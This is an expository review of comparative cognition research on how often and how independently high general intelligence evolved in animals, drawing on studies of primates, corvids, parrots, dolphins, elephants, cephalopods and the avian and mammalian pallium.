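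The ability to learn about compounds, or combinations of features, greatly increases how much there is to learn. Suppose an animal notices ten features of an object, such as colour and smell, and each can take five values. There are 50 possible cues if it can learn about only one feature at a time, but 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, if it can learn about whole combinations. Learning one of these every minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. No animal can learn without limit, but for most of them the limit is too high to matter.

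Ginsburg and Jablonka think most vertebrates have this ability, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They think sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms probably lack it, although researchers have not studied many of these animals closely. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, estimate that it evolved two or three times, depending on whether vertebrates and arthropods inherited it from a common ancestor. They use fossils to date the necessary brain structures in vertebrates and arthropods to the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago. Octopuses and their relatives appeared about 250 million years later. Jablonka and Ginsburg also treat this kind of learning as a sign of consciousness. That claim is far more controversial, but one can accept their account of learning without accepting it.

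The evidence for the full set of abilities is incomplete. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compound stimuli, but in separate experiments. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. Honeybees and fruit flies have learned about compounds in experiments on vision, but have shown second-order conditioning in experiments on smell, so they might have two limited mechanisms instead of one powerful one. This gap in the evidence is serious because a general ability has to rest on shared mechanisms.

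Even simple associative learning may not be a single ability. When pheasants were tested on four colour tasks, one factor explained 36% of the variation in their scores, not far above the 25% expected if the tasks were unrelated (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2019, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*).

### Skills that animals build by learning

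When an adult animal does something quickly and without effort, the skill may be inborn or it may have become automatic through practice. Burkart and colleagues therefore distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from secondary modules, which an animal learns and then uses automatically. Their example of rigid behaviour is a digging wasp that measures a hole before putting a larva and its food inside. If something interrupts the wasp, it starts the whole sequence again. Reading, by contrast, is learned. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a reading instinct, yet a fluent reader can hardly look at a word without reading it.

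The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a bolder version of this argument in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that children learn to imitate, use language and understand other minds much as they learn to read, although many psychologists consider these abilities largely inborn in humans. In her view, children are born with powerful general ways of learning, which they use to acquire more specialised ways of thinking from the people around them. Her claim about language is especially controversial. Burkart and colleagues take the more moderate position that the minds of humans and other vertebrates contain both kinds of module, in proportions that vary between species.

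Researchers could distinguish primary modules from secondary ones by raising animals of the same species in different surroundings. Primary modules should be much the same across the animals, while secondary modules should differ. Without such tests, a list of an adult animal's narrow skills probably overstates how many evolved directly.

Insects, worms and sea anemones can all learn by association, so the first vertebrates very likely could too. This also counts against the idea that early vertebrates had only modules. Burkart and colleagues' suggestion is more plausible if general ability means something more demanding, such as reasoning about a new problem.

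### Old circuits with new uses

The narrow-first account is nevertheless right about the earliest stage. Classical conditioning needs an existing reaction. The sea anemones already pulled in their tentacles when shocked, and training only linked this reaction to a light. Some fixed reactions must therefore have existed before associative learning.

Supporters of a narrow-first account can appeal to neural reuse to explain what happened later. In neural reuse, a circuit that evolved for one purpose takes on another, often while keeping the first. A possible example is Broca's area, a part of the human brain closely linked with language. Fiebach and Schubotz propose that it originally handled long sequences of many kinds, which might explain why toolmaking and language use overlapping parts of the brain. The example is imperfect, though, because a circuit that handles many kinds of sequence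 is already fairly general.

Reuse can also cause problems, because two tasks that need the same circuit at the same time can interfere with each other. Barron and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem in brains with several partly redundant pathways. One pathway can change its function while the others continue to do the original job, so a mutation that helps with a new task doesn't have to disrupt an old one.

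This is part of a larger theory about the layout of nervous systems. Barron and colleagues propose that there were five major transitions in how information moves through an animal, and that each allowed the animal's descendants to evolve new kinds of cognition.

| Layout | Examples | How information moves | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, sea anemones | Through local links between senses and muscles | Habituation, sensitisation, simple associations |
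| Centralised | Flatworms, roundworms | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining the senses, generalising, learning about context |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that later stages affect earlier ones | Working memory, links across time, simple abstract relationships |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Through several looping systems that work in parallel | Prediction over different timescales, more complex sequences of behaviour |
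| Reflective | Humans | Through pathways that the brain can represent and reorganise for a task | Efficient use of symbolic language, learning better ways to organise a task |

Barron and colleagues suggest that these layouts first spread because they were efficient. If ten parts of a body all need to communicate, linking every pair directly takes 45 connections (10 × 9 / 2), but linking each part to a central hub takes only 10. An eleventh part would add ten connections to the first system and one to the second. Loops also save space, because cells that process a signal several times can do the work of several layers.

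An animal with a new layout might therefore do exactly what its parents did, but more efficiently. Its distant descendants could then evolve abilities that the old layout would not have supported. This solves a problem for theories of general intelligence, since natural selection cannot favour a change because it will be useful millions of years later. But the theory is still speculative. Barron and colleagues offer it as an explanation of how the transitions could have happened, and a layout's efficiency today does not prove that it spread for that reason.

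Their theory only partly supports the narrow-first account. It explains how pressure to do old tasks with fewer resources could eventually produce broader abilities, but even the decentralised layout allows some associative learning. The theory also doesn't imply that lineages keep becoming more general. A centralised brain is easier to disable than a diffuse net, and a roundworm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. Recurrent networks are also harder to train.

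### Specialists outside their speciality

Research on individual development gives some support to a joint-growth account. Burkart and colleagues describe a model by van der Maas and colleagues in which mental abilities start out independent and then strengthen one another as a child grows. For example, better memory might help a child learn words, and knowing more words might make other things easier to remember. Larger brains take longer to mature, which would give these abilities more time to interact.

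Comparisons between species are less clear. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reports that primates that innovate more also tend to use more tools and learn more from one another. He sees this as a sign that different mental abilities can evolve together with few trade-offs. But these three abilities all involve flexible behaviour, and he classes spatial memory, birdsong and imprinting as more likely to be modular. A better test of whether abilities evolve together is to see how well animals with one extraordinary skill do at unrelated tasks.

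**Food-storing birds.** The nutcracker's memory for places, which gave it no advantage in remembering colours, is still the clearest case of a skill that stayed narrow. Some relatives of food-storing birds are highly inventive. Tits rank eighth among 362 bird genera in Lefebvre's count of innovations, and in 1921 blue tits near Southampton began opening milk bottles to drink the cream. Blue tits do not store food, so a memory for hiding places cannot explain their inventiveness.

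*Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders and often approaches them by a long detour. In 1997 Tarsitano and Jackson let these spiders look from a platform at prey and two raised routes, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders had to climb down and lose sight of the prey before starting along either route, yet they chose the correct one more often than the wrong one. Jackson, Carter and Tarsitano later tested *Portia* on a problem without prey. They put each spider on a small island and controlled whether leaping or swimming would let it escape. Spiders tended to repeat a method that had worked and to switch after one that had failed. This is flexible behaviour outside hunting, but trial and error could account for it, so it gives little reason to think that the spiders' planning had spread to a new kind of problem.

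Bats that hunt by sonar can catch insects in complete darkness, but this skill seems to have little connection with how well they learn in other ways. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef tested whether bats would avoid a new flavour after it had been followed by illness. Three species did, but common vampire bats did not. Vampire bats live entirely on blood, so they may have little use for learning which foods are poisonous. Their ancestors probably had this ability, in which case specialisation made these bats less general. One test of taste cannot show how general bats are overall, but it shows that a widespread form of learning can disappear, at least for one kind of problem.

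**Honeybees.** Honeybees learn their way around after a few short flights, and they tell one another about food with a largely innate dance. They have also done surprisingly well at tasks other than navigation and dancing. In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze marked with one colour and then choose the branch marked with the same colour. The bees could then match black-and-white patterns they had not been trained on, so they had learned something about sameness that was not tied to colour. In another version, the rule carried over between smells and colours. This is better evidence of generality than the spiders' escape from the island, because the bees applied a rule to a new kind of stimulus. Still, the bees were always choosing a path to sugar, and nothing in the experiment suggests that their ability came from the dance. Barron and colleagues argue that a small animal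 with a short life would gain little from much greater flexibility.

These cases give little support to the idea that one outstanding skill tends to grow into general ability. The bees' grasp of sameness, for example, probably owes more to their capacity for learning than to their dance. But the evidence is uneven, because researchers have given most specialists only a few tests outside their speciality. Researchers also tend to choose tasks they think an animal might solve, which could make the animals look more flexible than they are.

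### The step that remains uncertain

If general ability includes simple associative learning, the probability that an animal with a nervous system has general ability, given that it has narrow skills, or P(G | N), is close to one. This is not very informative, because most of these animals inherited both their ability to learn and some of their fixed reactions from ancient ancestors, so each species shouldn't be counted as a new success.

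If general ability is held to a higher standard, such as unlimited associative learning, it may have evolved only two or three times. Yet those lineages now include tens of thousands of vertebrate species and a very large number of insects. Most have kept a modest general ability without becoming nearly as flexible as an orangutan.

The more useful probability is therefore P(high generality | modest generality, C), the chance that a lineage that can already learn about many things will become able to solve a much wider range of new problems. Estimating it starts with counting the lineages that made this step.

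## How many times high general ability has evolved

The most careful count comes from primates. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, concluded that high general ability evolved at least four times in this one order of mammals: in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over a 75-year period and mostly in four primate journals, for reports of clever behaviour, and did not test any animals themselves.

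### Five behaviours in 62 species

Reader and colleagues scored each species on five behaviours: innovation (solving a problem in a new way), social learning (picking up a skill or information from another animal), extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food, such as a nut in its shell), tool use, and tactical deception (misleading another animal). If a report fitted two categories, such as a new use of a tool, the researchers dropped it so that one act could not raise two scores. They made an exception for social learning, because the animal that copies a trick is not the one that invented it. They found at least one report for 62 species.

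Scientists watch chimpanzees far more than lorises, so raw counts of reports would mostly measure how much each species has been studied. Reader and colleagues therefore plotted each species' number of reports against the number of articles published about it, drew a line through the points and scored each species by how far it fell above or below the line. A species scores high only if it has more reports than other species that scientists have studied as much.

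The ten correlations among the five corrected scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, compared with an average of 0.185 between cognitive tasks within a species in the review by Poirier and colleagues. One component accounted for 65% of the variance, compared with 20% if the five measures were unrelated. This component is a species-level general factor, which is a g factor computed across species instead of individuals.

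Closely related species tend to resemble each other, so 62 species are not 62 independent pieces of evidence. Reader and colleagues therefore analysed differences between relatives, testing, for example, whether a branch of the family tree with more tool use than its neighbour also had more deception. The factor still appeared, though its share fell to 53%. It also appeared when they left out the great apes, whose observers might be readier to see intelligence, and when they controlled for brain volume and body mass.

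The factor also predicts some things outside the original counts. Across 18 groups of primates, it accounted for 36% of the variation in an index of laboratory performance that Deaner and colleagues built from many tasks. Adjusting for relatedness reduced this to 23%, which was only just significant. The factor also accounted for 35% of the variation in neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain) relative to the rest of the brain, or 27% after the same adjustment. But the link disappeared with another measure of relative neocortex size.

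Later work has made the link with brain size less certain. In 2017, Street, Navarrete, Reader and Laland reported that primates with larger brains relative to their body size relied more on social learning. They then found an error in their body-mass data and withdrew that result in *Correction for "Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size in primates"*, although most of their main findings held.

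A species-level factor does not prove that one mental mechanism produces all five behaviours, because separate mechanisms could have evolved together, as Reader and colleagues accept. They also had no measure of spatial memory, the skill that stayed separate in nutcrackers.

### From scores to origins

To count how many times high general ability evolved, Reader and colleagues grouped the species into 28 genera, which reduced the noise from little-studied animals, and placed each genus's score on the primate family tree. High scores appeared in scattered places, with low-scoring relatives in between. Apes scored well above the other groups, averaging 1.55 on a scale where the average species scores zero. But Old World monkeys (−0.02), New World monkeys (−0.26) and lemurs and their relatives (−0.48) did not differ significantly, whereas a steady rise in intelligence along the line towards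 humans would have put monkeys above the lemur group.

The researchers then looked for the history that needed the fewest changes, and in that history high ability evolved four separate times. If it had evolved only once, in the common ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys, many of that ancestor's descendants would have had to lose it.

The number of origins depends on how high a score has to be. Lefebvre looked at innovation alone in the same primate data and counted "three or four" origins, since macaques no longer stood out after the correction for research effort. Baboons and macaques also belong to the same small branch of monkeys. Chimpanzees accounted for 60% of innovations, and great apes as a whole for 75%. Tool use is even more concentrated, with chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins accounting for 96% of cases. A researcher who required a high rate of tool use would therefore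 find two origins, one in great apes and one in capuchins.

Reports can also miss abilities that animals rarely need. Rooks, members of the crow family, use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild. A count of wild behaviour would miss their ability to use tools, and it might also miss that ability in a monkey whose food is easy to reach.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave 18 long-tailed macaques and olive baboons a set of tests that Herrmann and colleagues had designed for apes and children. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only in understanding space and using tools. This supports the high place of macaques and baboons in Reader's count. But Schmitt and colleagues tested no monkeys from low-scoring genera, which might have done just as well. If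 those monkeys did match the others, the count would fall, because all these monkeys could have inherited the ability from a shared ancestor.

### One simple test for 36 species

Giving the same experiment to many species avoids the biases of field reports. MacLean and colleagues (2014) made the largest such attempt in *The evolution of self-control*, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the A-not-B task, the experimenter repeatedly placed food under one container, then moved it to another in full view of the animal. The animal failed if it searched the first container. Absolute brain volume best predicted success across species.

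Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to *Corvus*, the genus of crows and ravens. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) then gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows.

| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
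| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin | 96% | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |

Jackdaws performed as well as gorillas, although their brains have about a hundredth of the volume, so absolute brain size cannot predict performance across birds and mammals together. It did predict performance among the ten bird species with results.

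The table is less useful for finding lineages with high general ability. Coyotes did as well as bonobos, though few researchers would rank the two together on other grounds. Experience with transparent objects also affects performance. The ravens, jackdaws and crows had seen clear plastic since they were young. Zebra finches and three other birds in MacLean's sample improved during their ten trials, as if they were still learning what a transparent wall was.

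Other researchers doubt that the two tasks measure self-control in the ordinary sense. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, praised the size of the dataset but rejected the conclusions drawn from it about how self-control evolved. Neither task makes an animal give up a small reward now for a bigger one later. MacLean's team also gave each animal only one A-not-B trial, so one lucky guess counted as a pass.

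Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed these data and found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task. They also analysed five supposed tests of self-control that Amici and colleagues had given to several primates, and found that the tests fell into two groups. One group contained A-not-B and waiting for a delayed reward. The other contained reaching around a clear barrier, which is much like the cylinder task, and two other tests. A species can therefore look advanced or ordinary depending on which "self-control" task a researcher picks.

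### Crows and parrots

Lefebvre and his colleagues counted innovations in birds much as Reader's team did in primates, and collected more than 2,300. After correction for research effort, *Corvus* scored more than eight standard deviations above the average bird genus. (A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.) At a lower cut-off, Lefebvre also lists raptors, woodpeckers, hornbills, gulls, kingfishers, roadrunners and herons. Birds could therefore add between one and eight lineages to the total, depending on the cut-off.

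Each score compares an animal with its own relatives, however, so bird and primate scores are not on the same scale. Chimpanzees were only four standard deviations above the primate average for innovation, but this does not show that crows are more inventive than chimpanzees, because the average bird may be less inventive than the average primate.

Comparing ravens and apes directly requires giving them the same tests. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted Herrmann's battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which pointed or pecked with their beaks where apes had used their hands. The battery had nine tasks about the physical world and six about the social world. The ravens followed food as it moved between cups, judged which of two piles was larger, chose between whole and broken strings, and used a person's gaze or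 pointing to find food. They were tested at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one bird stopped cooperating in the second round. Overall, they performed about as well at 4 months as at 16 months.

Pika and colleagues conclude that ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans in everything except spatial tasks. On those tasks, the paper's statistical model implies that a chimpanzee's odds of a correct choice (right choices divided by wrong ones) were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's about 2.5 times. The ravens' poor spatial performance is odd because they hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have treated the experimenter as a rival for the food.

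Elsewhere, the evidence for equality is weaker than the conclusion implies. A study of only eight birds can easily miss a real difference. In causal tasks, a chimpanzee's estimated odds of success were 1.45 times a raven's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 2.5. Ravens might be slightly better than chimpanzees at such tasks, or a good deal worse. Pika and colleagues also report that the gap between species varied significantly with the type of task, but the P value was 0.059, above the usual limit of 0.05. The experiment is still far better evidence of general ability than success on the cylinder task, because the same birds did reasonably well on many different problems.

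Parrots did badly on the same kind of battery. The four species tested by Krasheninnikova and colleagues performed at chance on all three physical scales and all three social ones. But parrots do very well in other experiments, so this result may not be enough to exclude them from a list of highly general animals. Goffin's cockatoos tested by Auersperg and colleagues held a piece of food in their beaks for up to 80 seconds to exchange it for something better. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* lists parrots, great apes and crows as the animals that tolerate the longest delays.

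The two batteries also differed in who gave the tests. The ravens worked with two people who had raised them, while the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters, none of whom had raised them, and four unfamiliar assistants. This might explain some of the difference in results, but so might a real lack of generality in parrots, and the existing results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

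### Whales, elephants and cephalopods

Much of the evidence for other candidate species comes from single tasks. Large sea mammals and elephants are expensive to keep and hard to test in large numbers, and tests designed for animals with hands or beaks rarely suit animals with flippers.

One of the clearest experiments on toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, tested cooperation. Jaakkola and colleagues (2018) had pairs of bottlenose dolphins swim across a lagoon and press two underwater buttons within a second of each other. The trainers sometimes sent one dolphin up to 20 seconds after its partner. The dolphin that left first learned to wait, and in later trials the two presses came 0.37 seconds apart on average. With enough practice, however, dolphins might learn to press when a partner arrives without understanding why the timing matters.

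Plotnik and colleagues set six pairs of Asian elephants a similar problem in 2011. Food lay on a sliding table with a rope threaded round it, and the table moved only if two elephants pulled both ends at once. If one pulled alone, the rope slipped out. Elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a late partner, and most did not pull when the partner could not reach the rope. One young elephant found an easier method, standing on her end of the rope while her partner pulled. This is the best sign of flexibility in the experiment, since nobody had taught her the method, but it comes from one animal.

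Cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, would be the most distantly related addition. In an experiment by Schnell and colleagues (2021), six cuttlefish could eat a less preferred food at once or wait for live shrimp. Their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, and those that waited longest also did better on a separate learning task. A link between two tasks is a step towards evidence of generality, but with six animals, one unusual cuttlefish could produce most of that link.

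Reviewers often claim more than these experiments support. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a review of why higher intelligence is rare, says that capuchins, elephants, whales and dolphins, and certain birds independently evolved abilities very similar to those of apes, including grief, compassion and a sense of number. This is an informed judgement based on many separate studies, which did not use a common scale for ranking an elephant against an orangutan.

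| Lineage | Main evidence | Basis for counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Field reports of five behaviours, several test batteries | Measurement |
| Capuchins | Field reports, especially of tool use | Measurement |
| Baboons and macaques | Field reports, one battery with 18 monkeys | Measurement, but sensitive to the cut-off |
| Crows and ravens | Field reports of innovation, one battery with eight ravens | Measurement among birds, judgement when ranked with apes |
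| Parrots | Long waits for better food, chance scores on a battery | Mostly judgement |
| Toothed whales | Experiments on single tasks | Judgement |
| Elephants | Experiments on single tasks | Judgement |
| Cephalopods | Experiments on single tasks | Judgement |

There are five measured cases, counting baboons and macaques separately. Four more are judgement calls, for a total of nine. A stricter researcher could count only two, great apes and crows, and a more generous one could add several other groups of birds.

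Better data comparing species would narrow this range, but most studies are not designed to collect them. *Systematic mapping and bibliometric analysis of meta-analyses on animal cognition* (Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues, 2025) examined 49 meta-analyses, which pooled the results of 1,824 original studies. Few of the meta-analyses compared abilities across species, and fewer still accounted for how the species were related.

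### Lineages that went the other way

Counts of living animals also miss lineages that gained high ability and then lost it. Brains can shrink as a lineage evolves. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of sheep and goats, lived on Majorca and Minorca with almost no predators. Köhler and Moyà-Solà estimated that its brain was about half as big as that of a mainland relative of the same weight. Montgomery and colleagues (2010) reconstructed a general trend towards larger brains in primates, with reversals in some lineages.

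Ravens and jackdaws show that a smaller brain does not prove that an animal became less able. Direct evidence of lost ability is much rarer than evidence of smaller brains, because behaviour leaves few fossils. Vampire bats probably lost the ability to learn which flavours are harmful, but nobody has shown that their ancestors had high general ability.

The primate count could still change if some lineages lost high ability. Macaques and baboons belong to a group that also includes geladas, mangabeys and mandrills. Geladas are closely related to baboons, while mangabeys and mandrills form a separate branch. If macaques and baboons gained high ability separately, there were two changes. If they inherited it from their common ancestor, there were three changes, one gain and then separate losses in geladas and in the ancestor of mangabeys and mandrills. Reader's method favours separate gains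 because they require fewer changes.

This treats a gain and a loss as equally likely. Yet a complicated ability may be much easier to lose than to evolve, especially if the brain tissue that supports it uses a lot of energy. Suppose a researcher gives each gain a weight of 3 and each loss a weight of 1. Two gains now add up to 6, while one gain and two losses add up to 5, so a single origin becomes the better explanation. The primate total would drop from four to three.

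Frequent losses would also make it hard to infer a rate from living animals. If lineages gain high ability at rate g and lose it at rate l, then after a long time the share that has it settles at

share = g / (g + l)

If high general ability is gained once per 900 million lineage-years and lost once per 100 million, the share of highly general animals is 10%. If both gains and losses happen ten times as often, the share is still 10%. The same proportion of highly general animals alive today can therefore result from very different numbers of origins.

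### Out of how many?

Even an exact count would not say how often high general ability evolves, because a frequency also needs a denominator.

Species make a poor denominator, although they are the easiest to count. Taxonomists sometimes split one species into two, which would lower the rate without any change in the animals. Reader and colleagues also left out species with no reports of clever behaviour. They included only 62 of the several hundred living primate species, and some of the others may lack reports only because nobody has watched them for long. A count of genera depends less on such gaps, though taxonomists also draw the boundaries of genera by convention.

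Lineage-years are better in principle, since a lineage that has existed for 20 million years has had more chances to evolve high general ability than one that split off recently. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one origin also uses lineage-years. They are calculated by adding up the lengths of all the branches on a family tree. The table below uses an invented round figure of 900 million lineage-years, based on an average of 15 primate lineages over 60 million years. It treats the great apes as a single origin throughout.

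| Cut-off | Origins | Per 100 species (62 in total) | Per 100 genera (28 in total) | Lineage-years per origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme rate of innovation (great apes) | 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 900 million |
| High rate of tool use (adds capuchins) | 2 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 450 million |
| High species-level factor (adds baboons and macaques) | 4 | 6.5 | 14.3 | 225 million |

The same animals thus give between 1.6 and 14.3 origins per hundred, depending on the cut-off and on whether one counts species or genera. A low cut-off and a count of genera raise the rate, so someone could make high ability look likely or unlikely by choosing the cut-off and the unit.

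Another problem is that a tree of living species omits extinct branches, and so undercounts lineage-years. If most extinct primates had ordinary abilities, the true rate of origins per lineage-year is lower than the estimate. But if some of them had evolved high ability, the count of origins is too low as well.

Chance adds more uncertainty because the count is so small. If origins happen at random and at a steady rate, a count of four is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number from about 1.1 to 10.2. Over 900 million lineage-years, that means between one origin per 820 million lineage-years and one per 88 million. The range is more than ninefold even if Reader's count and the invented denominator are both exactly right.

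For P(high generality | modest generality, C), the denominator should include only lineages that already had modest general ability and met the conditions C. If C requires only being a vertebrate, the group has roughly 70,000 living species. Four primate lineages plus crows, parrots, toothed whales and elephants would make eight origins, or about one for every 9,000 species. If C requires being a primate, the figure is one for every 16 of the species that Reader and colleagues scored. The gap could mean that primates had some feature that made high ability much more likely. But it also reflects where scientists have looked, since they have not searched 75 years of journals for intelligent behaviour in catfish, for example, as they have for primates.

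## Whether those origins were independent

Several of the nine lineages started with a great deal in common, so their nine origins are weaker evidence that high general ability evolves readily than nine unrelated origins would be. Baboons and macaques, for example, inherited nearly the same brain from a shared ancestor, so whatever made high general ability easy to evolve in one group probably made it easy in the other.

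In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve a similar trait, either by modifying something they both inherited or by starting largely from scratch. Bird and bat wings evolved separately, since their last common ancestor could not fly, but both are modified forelimbs, which that ancestor already had. Biologists often call this parallel evolution, in which similar traits arise through changes to the same inherited genes, tissues or developmental steps. An insect's wing has no bones and did not start as a vertebrate forelimb, so it comes much closer to convergence from scratch. If both groups inherited the trait itself, it counts as a single origin.

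These categories shade into one another, because all animals inherited some of the same genes. Eyes show what this does to a count.

### Eyes

In *On the evolution of photoreceptors and eyes* (1977), Salvini-Plawen and Mayr estimated that light-sensing organs had evolved separately at least 40 times, and perhaps as many as 65. Humans and octopuses both have camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, but their retinas differ. The human retina grows out of the embryo's brain, and its nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. The octopus retina grows from the embryo's outer surface and has its fibres at the back, so it has no blind spot.

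Genetic evidence later made these origins look less independent. Animal eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins that animals inherited from a very early ancestor. Many eyes also depend on PAX6, a gene that switches on other genes as the eye develops. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated the fruit fly's version of PAX6 in parts of the larva that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse version also produced extra eyes in flies, but they were many-faceted fly eyes.

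The number of origins depends on which part of the eye one counts. Camera eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses, but both groups inherited the ability to detect light with opsins from a common ancestor. Their shared use of the gene PAX6 to control eye development is harder to interpret. That ancestor may have had a simple eye controlled by PAX6, or the gene may have had a broader role in building the head and come to control eyes more than once.

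### The pallium in birds and mammals

Birds and mammals raise the same problem. Their last common ancestor, which lived some 320 million years ago, may have had much of the brain circuitry that ravens and apes now use, though nobody thinks it was as clever as a raven.

The relevant part of the brain is the pallium, the upper region of the forebrain. Mammals, birds and reptiles use it for learning, spatial memory, decisions and problem solving, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*. In mammals, most of the pallium forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and most of their pallium is a mass of neuron clusters called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Another group of clusters, the hyperpallium, lies above the DVR.

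Bird and mammal brains are much more alike in wiring than in shape. In both groups, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. These combine the signals and pass them to output neurons, which send signals to other parts of the brain. Harvey Karten mapped such circuits in pigeons in the 1960s and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different areas of the pallium. He concluded that they had evolved separately. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the disagreement lasted for decades because each side kept to its own method.

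Evidence from embryos also supported Karten's side. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, studied chickens and turtles and proposed that the common ancestor already had several of the neuron types now found in different layers of the neocortex. They proposed that mammals later arranged these types in layers, while reptiles and birds arranged them side by side.

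### The order in which neurons form

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared the pallium cell by cell. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues examined when and where each part of the circuit forms in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected chick and gecko embryos at several stages with EdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons do not divide once formed, so the label marks those that formed soon after the injection. The researchers compared the results with the known order of neuron formation in mice.

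| Structure | Embryonic source | Part of the circuit that forms first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal (upper) pallium | Output neurons |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal pallium | Output neurons |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal pallium | No fixed order |
| Chick DVR | Mostly ventral (lower) pallium | Input neurons |
| Gecko DVR | Ventral pallium | Input neurons |

The neurons of the DVR and the neocortex therefore come from different places and form in a different order. In mammals, the ventral pallium mostly produces the amygdala and areas that process smell. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early, pooling the cells and grouping them by similarity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, came almost entirely from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons,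 which damp signals down, did.

Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) concludes that the circuits evolved separately. Marco Grillo, a co-author, compares them to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits well because structures that evolved separately can still share much of their material.

The gecko results complicate this conclusion. In the dorsal pallium of both mice and geckos, output neurons form first, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think the two animals probably share features of this sequence. If so, part of the mammalian circuit could have come from an ancestor shared with birds, and birds could have changed it later. But the experiment used only eight gecko embryos, too few for a statistical test.

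A deeper objection is that evolution can change how an embryo builds a structure while the structure survives. A circuit could then be 320 million years old even though chicks and mice now assemble it differently. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that their methods cannot rule this out. They reply that the cerebellum, a brain region that birds and mammals did inherit, still forms in the same order across these groups. They add that nobody has described the three-part circuit in amphibians, which would be expected to have it if it were very old. The cerebellum is only one example, though, and some researchers trace the neocortex back much further. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* dates its basic connections to the first vertebrates.

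### Matching cells with different origins

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, a preprint of the second *Science* paper, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared these with cells from mice and green anole lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons had a clear match in the mouse, as did many excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged much more.

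Zaremba and colleagues' most surprising result is that neurons in two regions of the chicken brain grew more alike as hatching approached, even though they come from different parts of the embryo. The regions are the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which makes up most of the DVR. The team analyzed 142,429 cells from the chick pallium across eight stages. In adults, some neurons from the two regions were almost impossible to tell apart. Thousands of stretches of DNA differed in accessibility between types of excitatory neuron, but none differed significantly between matching cells from the two regions. The team suspects that the many new sights and sounds after hatching complete the process.

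If neurons with different origins can become nearly identical within one chicken, a chicken neuron and a mouse neuron could also have become similar independently. This weakens any argument that infers a shared ancestor from the similarity of cells alone.

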